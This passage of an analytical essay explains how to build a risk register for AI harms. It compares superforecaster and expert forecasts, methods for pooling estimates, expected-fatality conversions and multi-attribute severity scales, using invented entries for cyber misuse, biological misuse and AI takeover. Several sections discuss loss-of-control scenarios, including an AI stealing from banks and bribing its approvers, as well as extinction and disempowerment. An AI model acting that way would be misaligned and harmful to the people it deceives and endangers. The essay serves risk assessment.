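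Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four tests of AI progress, while experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the year it happened. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk.

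People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar thinks this might be a reason to trust the lower numbers, but also notes that superforecasters are a small group who talk to each other a lot, and that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Waiting to see whether humanity survives will not help much to settle the disagreement. Humanity has a 97% chance of avoiding extinction by AI this century if the experts are right and a 99.6% chance if the superforecasters are right, so survival would be barely any evidence for either side.

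### Forecasts from 2026

The newest figures come from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public in waves since June 2025. In the May and June 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, this time under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

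| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow-progress figure for 2100 is close to the superforecasters' 2.13% in the 2022 tournament, and the rapid-progress figure is close to the experts' 12%. However, a follow-up survey suggests that most of the two groups' disagreement was not about how fast AI would advance. When both groups assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, down from about nine times.

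An analyst using the LEAP numbers has to decide how likely rapid progress is. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and equally likely, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 0.54%. With a one in ten chance of rapid progress, it would be 0.17%. Forecasters have a record of underestimating AI, which is a reason not to set the chance of rapid progress very low. Superforecasters have already changed their view of how fast AI is progressing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

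Experts and superforecasters agree more about smaller events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Most expected it to come from cyber attacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

### Thresholds and dates

Forecasts with different thresholds can look like a disagreement. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, took as one starting point a 33.5% chance over ten years of a pandemic that kills at least a million people. That is far higher than the tournament's 0.8% for engineered pathogens, but it includes natural pandemics, and the tournament's threshold is about 800 times higher. Samotsvety got the 33.5% by counting four times in a century when deaths rose above its threshold, which is 4% a year. Deaths were above that threshold in 12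 separate years, so treating each of those years as a new pandemic would give 72% over ten years.

Dates cause a similar problem, because an analyst can't get a one-year estimate for the register by simply dividing a forecast for 2100 by the number of years. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, an average of about 0.16% a year, but only a 0.35% chance by 2030, or about 0.04% a year. The superforecasters' yearly average to 2100 was 22 times their average to 2030. Both groups expected most of the danger to come after 2030, so the analyst should start from the forecast with the nearest date.

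The format of the answer can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested that. A cautious analyst would ask each expert for both formats and follow up on any mismatch.

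### Ranges and a column for evidence

A single number hides all of this, so each entry needs a range and a separate grade for the strength of its evidence. The ranges below are invented, like the entries.

| Invented entry | Chance per year | Plausible range | Evidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 30% | 20% to 45% | Strong | Similar attacks, loss data, tests on simulated networks |
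| Biological misuse | 0.25% | 0.05% to 1.2% | Moderate | A few past attacks, uplift trials, forecasts |
| AI takeover | 0.1% | 0.001% to 1% | Weak | Behavioural tests, arguments, forecasts |

The top of the takeover range is a thousand times the bottom, while the top of the cyber misuse range is just over twice the bottom. The central figure for biological misuse is clearly higher than the one for takeover, but their ranges overlap, so either could be likelier.

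The evidence grade should never change the probability. Weak evidence is as much a reason to think the true figure is higher as to think it is lower, so a reviewer should not reduce a weakly supported 0.1% to 0.02%. The grade is useful for other purposes, such as deciding where more research would help and how soon to review the entry again.

The World Internet Conference already grades evidence and severity separately. It describes real-world exposure to catastrophic and existential risks as limited, and the evidence for them as mainly tests and expert opinion. However, it gives a single grade to a category that includes both AI that lowers the barriers to dangerous capabilities and AI that escapes human control. A risk register needs separate grades for biological misuse and takeover.

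### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose two experts estimate the chance of takeover over the same period, one at 10% and the other at 0.01%. The simple average is 5.005%.

The alternative is to average log odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the experts' odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 9,999. The natural logarithms of those odds are −2.20 and −9.21, and their average is −5.70. Converting back gives odds of about 1 to 300, or a probability of 0.33%. The simple average of the same answers is 15 times as high. If the estimate for biological misuse over that period were 1%, takeover would rank as more likely than misuse under the simple average but less likely under the log-odds average.

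The simple average makes sense if the analyst thinks one of the experts is right but cannot tell which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 10%, so the average cannot fall below 5%, however low the other expert's estimate is. The weakness of this method is that it barely reflects how low that estimate is. If the second expert had said 0.0001%, a hundred times lower, the simple average would hardly change, while the log-odds average would fall to 0.03%. Because averaging log odds gives more weight to such confidence, it suits experts who each hold part of the evidence and have reported it carefully. But it also gives a carelessly certain expert great influence, and a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero.

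Many studies, including the tournament, report the median instead. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. This is good evidence for pooling in general, but most of those questions concerned the next few years, so they provide little evidence about how to pool extreme disagreements over rare events. With only two experts, the median is the same as the simple average.

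For takeover, the simple average is the safer default, because the experts disagree about how the world works and nobody has shown which of them is right. The organisation should use the same method for every entry and keep the individual estimates on file. If two biology experts said 0.2% and 0.3%, both methods would give about 0.25%, so the choice of method affects almost only the takeover entry.

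### Does a guess belong in the register?

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Cyber misuse is close to risk in this sense, and takeover is close to uncertainty. One response is to keep numbers out of the takeover entry, because readers who see a figure such as 0.1% in a spreadsheet may mistake an opinion for a measurement. The World Internet Conference avoids this problem by comparing risks in words, without numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences.

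Collman and colleagues think developers' safety frameworks already treat deep uncertainty as manageable risk. Developers list the dangers they can foresee, set capability thresholds for each and test whether the model reaches them. If it doesn't, they proceed as if the remaining risk were acceptable, although they haven't estimated the chance that a test missed something or that the list was incomplete. The five frameworks in the review date from December 2023 to March 2025, and OpenAI, for one, has since replaced its framework, but the criticism applies to any framework that works this way.

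Nobody can calculate the probability of a danger that nobody has imagined, but Collman and colleagues still want developers to publish estimates of total risk, of how reliable their safeguards are and of how much residual risk they will accept, even when the figures are guesses. This is partly so that outsiders can attack the numbers, since they can't challenge an assumption that a company has never stated. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped to run the tournament, gives a more modest reason for making estimates, which is that forecasts repeated over the years show how beliefs about a risk are changing.

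The case for including a number is stronger, mainly because a developer that releases a model has already judged the chance of takeover to be low enough, even if nobody wrote that down. A blank cell also tends to end up at the bottom of a sorted list. But the sceptics are right about how people misuse such numbers. If moving a probability within its range would change a decision, the people responsible should see the whole range and decide for themselves rather than rely on the spreadsheet's ranking. The register should also have a row for harms nobody has listed, with a wide range and the weakest evidence grade.

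## Converting every harm to expected fatalities

The simplest way to combine likelihood with severity is to multiply an entry's yearly probability by the number of people who would die. The biological entry has a 0.25% chance of killing 2 million people, or 5,000 expected deaths a year. The takeover entry has a 0.1% chance of happening and a one in four chance of then killing all 8 billion people, or 2 million expected deaths a year.

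The cyber entry needs another step because most of its harm is financial. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Agencies use figures like this to decide whether a safety measure, such as a crash barrier, is worth its cost. At $10 million a life, the entry's $8 billion in losses count as 800 deaths. Adding the 20 actual deaths gives 820, and a 30% annual chance of 820 deaths gives 246 expected deaths a year.

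| Invented entry | Chance per year | Deaths, or their equivalent, if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 30% | 820 | 246 |
| Biological misuse | 0.25% | 2 million | 5,000 |
| AI takeover | 0.1% | 2 billion on average | 2 million |

This ranking is the reverse of the order by likelihood. Takeover scores 400 times as high as biological misuse, which scores about 20 times as high as cyber misuse.

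A register with no exchange rate between lives and money, which some people would prefer, still needs a way to record the $8 billion loss. If it counts only deaths, the cyber entry falls from 246 to 6. A better objection is that the rate is uncertain. With a lower value per life, the same financial loss converts to more deaths, and below about $480,000 a life the cyber entry would outrank the biological one. A register that covers poor countries might use a value near that, because people with low incomes can pay less to avoid small risks. Cyber misuse would outrank takeover only if the value were below about $1,200 a life, which is not plausible.

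### The probability that decides the ranking

Takeover outranks biological misuse when its expected deaths exceed 5,000 a year. If a takeover would kill 2 billion people, that happens at any yearly probability above 1 in 400,000. This probability is unmeasured, and two analysts who put it at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million would rank the two harms in opposite orders.

The share of takeovers that kill everyone is just as uncertain. If it were 1% instead of 25%, takeover would score 80,000, and the probability at which it drops below biological misuse would rise to 1 in 16,000.

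The defence of the method is that ranking takeover against biological misuse requires knowing only whether the probability of takeover is above or below 1 in 400,000. With the plausible ranges from the previous section, biological misuse scores between 1,000 and 24,000, and takeover between 20,000 and 20 million. The order changes only if takeover is at the very bottom of its range and biological misuse is near the top. Even fairly sceptical forecasters would put takeover first. The 2022 superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. Dividing by 22, the ratio between their long-run and near-term averages for AI catastrophes, leaves about 1 in 450,000, which is still higher than the 1 in 1.6 million at which extinction by AI would match the biological entry.

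This defence works against people who think takeover is unlikely, but not against those who think it is practically impossible. The bottom of the range is also an opinion, and someone who puts the probability at one in ten million has no reason to accept it. With this method, they can at least see which number to dispute.

Takeover scores higher partly because its entry includes extinction, while the biological entry has a single outcome of 2 million deaths. If 1% of the biological attacks killed everyone instead, that entry would score about 205,000, and takeover would score about 10 times higher instead of 400 times. The takeover entry is also too simple, because takeovers that stop short of extinction could still kill billions. If a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, as Redwood Research guesses, the entry's score would double to 4 million. Analysts should therefore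 use a range of outcomes for all entries or for none of them.

A takeover entry of 2 million expected deaths need not take up the whole safety budget, because the size of a risk doesn't show how much a given sum can reduce it. Suppose $10 million of extra screening would cut the biological risk by a tenth, preventing 500 expected deaths. Spending the money on takeover would prevent more expected deaths only if it cut that risk by more than one part in 4,000. Nobody can measure a reduction that small either, so the difficulty is now in estimating how effective the work against takeover would be, rather than how probable takeover is.

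### How far its advocates take it

By 2024, three leading developers had published policies that tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed limits on the risk itself, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. If the limits for cyber and biological risks use the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, a developer can hold both to the same level and divide its safety resources consistently. With capability thresholds alone, a developer may unknowingly tolerate far more danger from one capability than from another.

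However, Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions rather than determine them, because incident data are scarce and nobody fully understands why AI systems fail. The estimates would mainly help developers choose capability thresholds. They also expect companies to bias their estimates downwards when a release depends on the result, so they suggest having regulators check the estimates, or splitting a scenario into stages and asking different assessors about each. Another objection is that people will never agree on the value of a life or on how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues reply that developers already settle these questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

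*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) later supplied the arithmetic, breaking a scenario into how often someone starts it, the chance that it runs to completion and the harm that results. One advantage is that analysts can check their estimates against events. If they predict a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, they know to revise their model.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to try to give all developers common minimum thresholds. For each kind of attack, expected harm is *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the difference between the totals with and without AI.

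For cyber misuse, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, where 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in harm per success come to $100 billion. They then suppose that the public has access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that this adds 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the added attempts succeed. The extra harm from this ransomware would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten kinds, the extra harm would be $67.9 billion a year.

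That total is an illustration, as Anterola and colleagues stress, and some of its inputs are weak. The 60% comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. Multiplying estimated success rates for the separate stages of such an attack gives 8.4%, and Anterola and colleagues don't explain the gap. The gap has a limited effect on the total because nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes. The calculation also leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI. If their AI tools offset 75% of the extra harm from those common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

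How a developer releases the model has a much bigger effect. Letting anyone download it would double the harm to $135.8 billion, while restricting it to vetted customers would cut the harm to $0.32 billion. The multipliers behind those figures are guesses, but they show why a cyber entry should state who has access to the model.

At $10 million a life, $67.9 billion equals 6,790 deaths a year, more than the invented biological entry's 5,000. The invented cyber entry scores only 246 because it covers one type of attack on one type of company. Splitting a risk into narrow rows distorts this ranking, as it does a ranking by likelihood.

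For biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues write the same formula with casualties as the unit, but do not put numbers into it. The record of biological attacks is too short to check estimates of any of the three terms, whereas bad estimates of cybercrime can be caught using police reports and insurance claims. Anterola and colleagues also find no public test that covers the whole process, has been repeated by several organisations and remains hard for current models.

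They most want expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, because help at an easy stage matters little. Suppose an attack has four stages with success chances of 50%, 10%, 10% and 10%, for an overall chance of 0.05%. A model that makes the first stage certain only doubles the overall chance, while one that raises each of the other three to 20% multiplies it by eight. Attackers may also have several routes through a stage, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of getting through.

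Thin evidence is a good reason not to write a biological threshold into a rule every developer must follow. A register can still use the rough figure from the surveys of specialists, as long as it shows the range.

Anterola and colleagues abandon expected harm for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. They think it could raise the risk of losing control, but see no feasible way to model the harm because it has no precedent. They instead propose a threshold based on speed, which a model crosses if it causes AI progress to run at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They tested this on Mythos Preview using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score had risen from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as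 fast and the model did not cross the threshold.

An estimate expressed as a multiple of a trend cannot go in the same column as expected deaths. The most detailed recent argument for measuring risk by expected harm therefore provides a dollar figure for cyber misuse, but no way to rank takeover against a biological attack.

Other frameworks also lack a common unit of harm. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected size of the harm, but leaves users to decide how to measure harm in their own field. *R-BED* (2026) gives each category of harm its own unit, such as money, hours of outage or people affected, and doesn't claim to price non-financial harms.

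### Pricing loss of control in dollars

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) reviews 130 works and finds 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of which describe an outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost in dollars. In the least costly scenario, at $3 billion, an AI system steals from financial institutions and bribes people to approve its work. The paper assigns the most costly outcome, human extinction at $543.5 trillion, to four of the 12.

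Stix and colleagues wanted to separate minor malfunctions from disasters, and the scale does that reasonably well. All 12 scenarios cost more than $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted threshold US officials had used for counting a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not cover incidents that cost less, which they call deviations. They call the eight costly but containable scenarios "bounded" loss of control, and the four that end in extinction "strict".

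The prices are less suitable for a risk register because they imply very different values for a life. The figure for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion estimate from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to $80,000 trillion, about 147 times Stix and colleagues' figure.

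Mixing the two values would remove most of the takeover entry's lead over the biological entry. If an analyst takes $543.5 trillion as the cost of extinction and converts it at $10 million a life, extinction counts as 54 million deaths instead of 8 billion. The takeover entry then falls from 2 million expected deaths a year to about 13,600, less than three times the biological entry.

The other cost estimates are inconsistent too. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost of one engineered pandemic at $120 trillion by assuming that it kills 25% to 35% of humanity and valuing each death at $50,000. They put another at $14.4 trillion by assuming that it does as much economic damage as COVID-19, with no separate cost for the deaths. Their figure for a conflict between the United States and China includes lost trade but not the fighting. These choices are understandable when the original scenarios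 are vague, but an analyst should not rank the results.

Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. The theft scores about 64 and extinction 100, although the harm from extinction is about 180,000 times as large. Multiplying these scores by probabilities would wrongly make a 1% chance of the theft look worse than a 0.1% chance of extinction. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities and don't make this mistake, but a reader who copied the scores into a register might.

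The economic proxy also misses human disempowerment, the harm that distinguishes takeover from other disasters. The graph has a second axis for persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun. But the scenarios contain little information about persistence, so both axes use the same dollar figure and the second adds no information. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of scope because it is too uncertain. Yet two of their scenarios come from works on permanent disempowerment, by Carlsmith and the philosopher Leonard Dung. They score both as extinction, since Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment and Carlsmith calls it a salient route. The scale has no score for a takeover that everyone survives, which could even appear as a gain if AI systems ran the economy well.

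### Extra weight for large accidents

Measured by expected deaths, the certain loss of 100 lives is equal to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million. Some regulators reject that equivalence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes the standard safety definition of risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, which allows rules other than multiplication.

A frequency-number curve distinguishes the two. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows how often per year an event kills at least *N* people. If we count only actual deaths, the curve for the invented register has three steps.

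| Deaths | Expected events per year with at least this many deaths |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.303 |
| 2 million | 0.00275 |
| 8 billion | 0.00025 |

The area under the curve equals total expected deaths, so the curve gives the single number and also shows where the deaths come from. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly models catastrophic AI losses with separate variables for the number of events and the size of each loss. But the curve leaves out the $8 billion in cyber losses and the takeovers that kill nobody, unless the analyst converts them to deaths first.

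Regulators draw a line across such a graph and treat anything above it as unacceptable. If the line follows *C*/*N*, where *C* is a constant, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The Dutch nuclear industry's line, which Koessler and colleagues cite, is steeper and requires such an accident to be a hundred times as rare. It allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with 10 deaths, and 1 in 10 million for those with 100.

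An analyst can apply the same idea to a ranking by multiplying each outcome's probability by *N* raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 gives expected deaths, and an exponent of 2 matches the slope of the Dutch line. That exponent of 2 increases takeover's lead over biological misuse from 400 times to 1.6 million times, so takeover would rank first at any yearly probability above 1 in 1.6 billion. Even an exponent of 1.2 raises the lead to about 2,100 times.

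The argument for a higher exponent is that large disasters do damage that the death count leaves out. A country that loses half its population may also lose its hospitals and government, and extinction prevents future generations from existing. The argument against it is that it can sacrifice lives. With an exponent of 2, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill 100 each, so a regulator using it would be indifferent between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing 10,000.

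The objection is stronger, at least for a register that includes extinction. If a disaster would destroy hospitals or governments, the analyst can estimate the further deaths and add them to *N*, and that estimate is easier to check than an exponent. Rules written for industrial accidents also give absurd results for extinction. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the Dutch line would allow a yearly probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³, which no developer could show it had met. Regulators disagree even about ordinary accidents. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies between industries and countries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

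### What a takeover without deaths is worth

Expected fatalities leave out the harm in the three quarters of hypothetical takeovers in which nobody dies. An analyst can include it by giving loss of control a death-equivalent, a fraction between 0 and 1 for how bad the loss is for each person compared with dying. Stix and colleagues mention a similar alternative to their dollar scale, which scores the damage to each affected person's health from 0 to 1. They do not develop it, and a health score would still leave out the harm to people who are physically well but powerless. Koessler and colleagues say that harms should not be neglected because they are hard to measure, but they give no figure for loss of control.

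If the death-equivalent is *d*, the takeovers without deaths add 0.1% × ¾ × 8 billion × *d*, or 6 million × *d*, to the entry's score.

| Death-equivalent per person | Added by takeovers without deaths | Total for the takeover entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 2.06 million |
| 0.1 | 600,000 | 2.6 million |
| 1 | 6 million | 8 million |

Takeover ranks first in every row because of the extinction cases, and even the highest death-equivalent only quadruples its total. The death-equivalent matters much more to someone who thinks AI systems might seize power but would have little reason to kill anyone. If no takeover caused deaths, the entry would score zero on fatalities alone and rank last, below an attack on a hospital supplier. Any death-equivalent over 1/1,600 would move it above biological misuse. For an individual, that threshold is like being willing to accept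 a 1 in 1,600 chance of death to prevent a permanent loss of human control.

The obvious objection to expressing the loss of self-government as a number of deaths is that any such number is made up. People disagree about how much self-government matters, and some might welcome rule by AI systems if it made them richer and safer. A survey could ask what risk of death people would accept to avoid such rule, but few respondents would have a clear idea of what they were being asked to imagine. Their answers would also depend on how the AI systems treated people, since a comfortable life without political power is very different from captivity.

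Those are good reasons to give the death-equivalent as a range, but not to set it at zero. Zero is also a made-up number, and it implies that permanent disempowerment does no harm. The value of a statistical life has a similar weakness, but it draws on choices people make about real risks. Nobody has chosen whether to live under an AI takeover, so a death-equivalent has no comparable evidence behind it. An analyst who uses one should show the 2 million expected deaths and the addition for lost control in separate columns, so that anyone who rejects the addition can remove it.

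## Scoring harms on several attributes

Converting every harm to deaths gives a register a single unit, but the harm of permanently losing human control then depends on a made-up exchange rate. A multi-attribute score keeps the kinds of harm apart for longer. The analyst lists the kinds that matter, called attributes, and scores each outcome on each attribute from 0, for no harm, to 1, for the worst case the register covers. Every attribute has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the severity of an outcome is the weighted sum:

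*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is the outcome's score on the first attribute and *w*₁ is that attribute's weight. Governments already describe disasters with lists of attributes. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a US method for assessing national risks, has attributes covering health, safety, security, the economy, the environment and governance.

Suppose a register has only two attributes, deaths and human control, and leaves probabilities aside for now. The scale for deaths has to run from one to 8 billion. On a linear scale where 8 billion deaths score 1, an epidemic that kills 2 million people scores 0.00025, which is too small to see on a chart. An analyst might prefer a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount. If one death scores 0 and 8 billion deaths score 1, then *N* deaths score log *N* ÷ log 8 billion,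 and 2 million deaths score 0.64.

A takeover in which nobody dies scores 0 for deaths and 1 for control. If control has weight *w*, that takeover has severity *w*, and the biological attack has severity 0.64 × (1 − *w*). The takeover is worse if *w* exceeds about 39%. On the ordinary scale, it is worse if *w* exceeds 0.025%.

Suppose a committee gives control a weight of 20% because it seems about a quarter as important as deaths. On the logarithmic scale, the biological attack scores 0.51 and the takeover scores 0.20. On the ordinary scale, the attack scores 0.0002 and the takeover still scores 0.20. The facts and weights are the same in both cases, but the takeover goes from less than half as bad as the attack to a thousand times as bad.

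### Where the weights come from

The committee went wrong by weighting topics. A weight makes sense only as a judgement about a change from the bottom of one scale to the top, which decision analysts call a swing. To set swing weights, people imagine a world with no deaths and full human control, then say whether they would rather prevent the death of all 8 billion people or a permanent loss of control that everyone survives. They give the worse change 100 points and rate the other against it. If extinction gets 100 and loss of control gets 50, dividing by the total of 150 gives weights of 67% and 33%.

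The 39% threshold corresponds to 64 points for loss of control, because 64 ÷ 164 is 39%. On the logarithmic scale, 2 million deaths also score 64 points, so the choice of weight depends on whether losing control for good is worse than 2 million deaths. Someone who thinks it is will give control a weight of more than 39% on the logarithmic scale and more than 0.025% on the ordinary one, and both scales will then produce the same ranking. The weight also has to change with the scale's range. If the ordinary scale stopped at 100 million deaths, this person would need a weight of at least 2%, because the gap in deaths between the best and worst outcomes would be much smaller.

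Swing weights can't correct a scale whose shape doesn't match people's values. On the logarithmic scale, about 89,000 deaths score 0.5, which makes them half as bad as human extinction. Going from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 counts as much as going from 800 million to 8 billion. Anyone who thinks that every death matters equally has to use a linear scale, even if it is awkward to chart.

The logarithmic scale distorts the ranking more once the analyst includes probabilities again. A quarter of the invented takeovers score 1 for deaths and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. The computer outage caused by the attack on the hospital supplier, counted as 820 deaths, scores 0.29, so an average takeover is rated less deadly than the outage. If the analyst multiplies each entry's score by its yearly probability, takeover outranks biological misuse only if control has more than 57% of the weight,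 and it outranks the hospital attack only if control has about 99%.

Decision theorists therefore distinguish two kinds of scale. A value function describes how bad outcomes are when they are certain, but an analyst may average numbers across probabilities only if they come from a utility function. For someone who is indifferent between one certain death and a one in a million chance of a million deaths, the number of deaths is a utility function but its logarithm is not.

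### Harms that overlap

Adding up scores also requires the attributes to be independent, meaning that worsening one adds the same amount of harm whatever the levels of the others. Money and lives are nearly independent in the cyber entry, since losing $8 billion is about equally bad whether or not 20 people also die.

Deaths and control fail the test. Suppose control has 39% of the weight and deaths have 61%. Extinction through an AI takeover scores 1 overall because it reaches the maximum on both attributes. Extinction through a terrorist's pathogen scores only 0.61 because no AI system took control, even though everyone dies in both cases. One repair is to define control as people's control over their own future, so that extinction from any cause scores 1 on that attribute. Another is to add a term that multiplies the two scores together to correct for the overlap, but somebody then has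 to choose the size of that term as well.

### A scale with ten kinds of harm

The most ambitious attempt to put AI risks on one severity scale is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covered 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, except in a question about their top concerns.

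The scale has five levels and covers ten kinds of harm. The table gives the top three levels for three of these kinds. The other seven are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, rights violations and loss of privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
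| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The scale has no weights. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any of the harms reached. This rule has advantages over a weighted sum because extra columns for the same harm make no difference and zeros in other columns don't lower a catastrophe's score. With equal weights of 10%, a takeover without deaths could reach the top level for rights, democratic norms and privacy, while an epidemic might reach it only for deaths and money, so the ranking would depend on how many columns the designers had given to each subject.

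But under this rule, the descriptions of the levels, known as anchors, set the weights. The catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 a life. The severe level starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million a life. Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors might not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in could belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The scale also has a gap, since a $50 billion loss is too large for the severe level and too small for the catastrophic level. The gap appeared when the team raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year.

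For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points over the five levels, looking five years ahead and assuming no new measures against AI risks. Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe in five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |

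Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by companies and governments would lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 points to 9%, implying a chance of roughly 17% without them. The same efforts would lower the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks to 12%.

These figures don't show that misuse outranks loss of control. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes 17%. The rows also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so according to the study, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong both there and under weapons. Biological and cyber attacks share a row, so the results can't show which of the two ranks higher.

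The tie at 3.49 is weak evidence that the risks are equally severe, because the average treats the five severity levels as equally far apart. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. A risk that is certain to reach level 3, where at most 99 people are killed or injured, averages 3. A risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5 also averages 3, even though it has a 50% chance of killing more than a million people or causing harm the scale treats as equally bad.

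The chances of catastrophe avoid this problem, but they look very high compared with those in the invented register. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, while biological misuse has a 0.25% chance in the register. Much of the difference may come from the low threshold for a catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is enough, and Anterola and colleagues' starting estimate for cybercrime was already $500 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35% from the 2022 forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. Selection may matter too, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

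The scale's worst feature for a register that includes takeover is that its top level has no upper limit. Suppose every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks killed 2 million people. Misalignment would cause as many expected deaths if only 1 in 3,200 of its catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed nobody. The experts might think the true share is far higher or lower, but they can't record that on this scale, because 2 million deaths and 8 billion deaths fall in the same level.

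A harm without a column of its own is also hard to score. The study covered the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten columns covers harm to them, and experts found it hard to adapt the column on human rights. The team left the results out of its main charts and warned readers not to conclude from the low ratings that the subject is unimportant. Human control over AI has no column either. An expert who imagined an AI takeover that everyone survived would have had to score it as authoritarian lock-in or the abolition of rights, the nearest equivalents under human rulers.

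### The UK's National Risk Register

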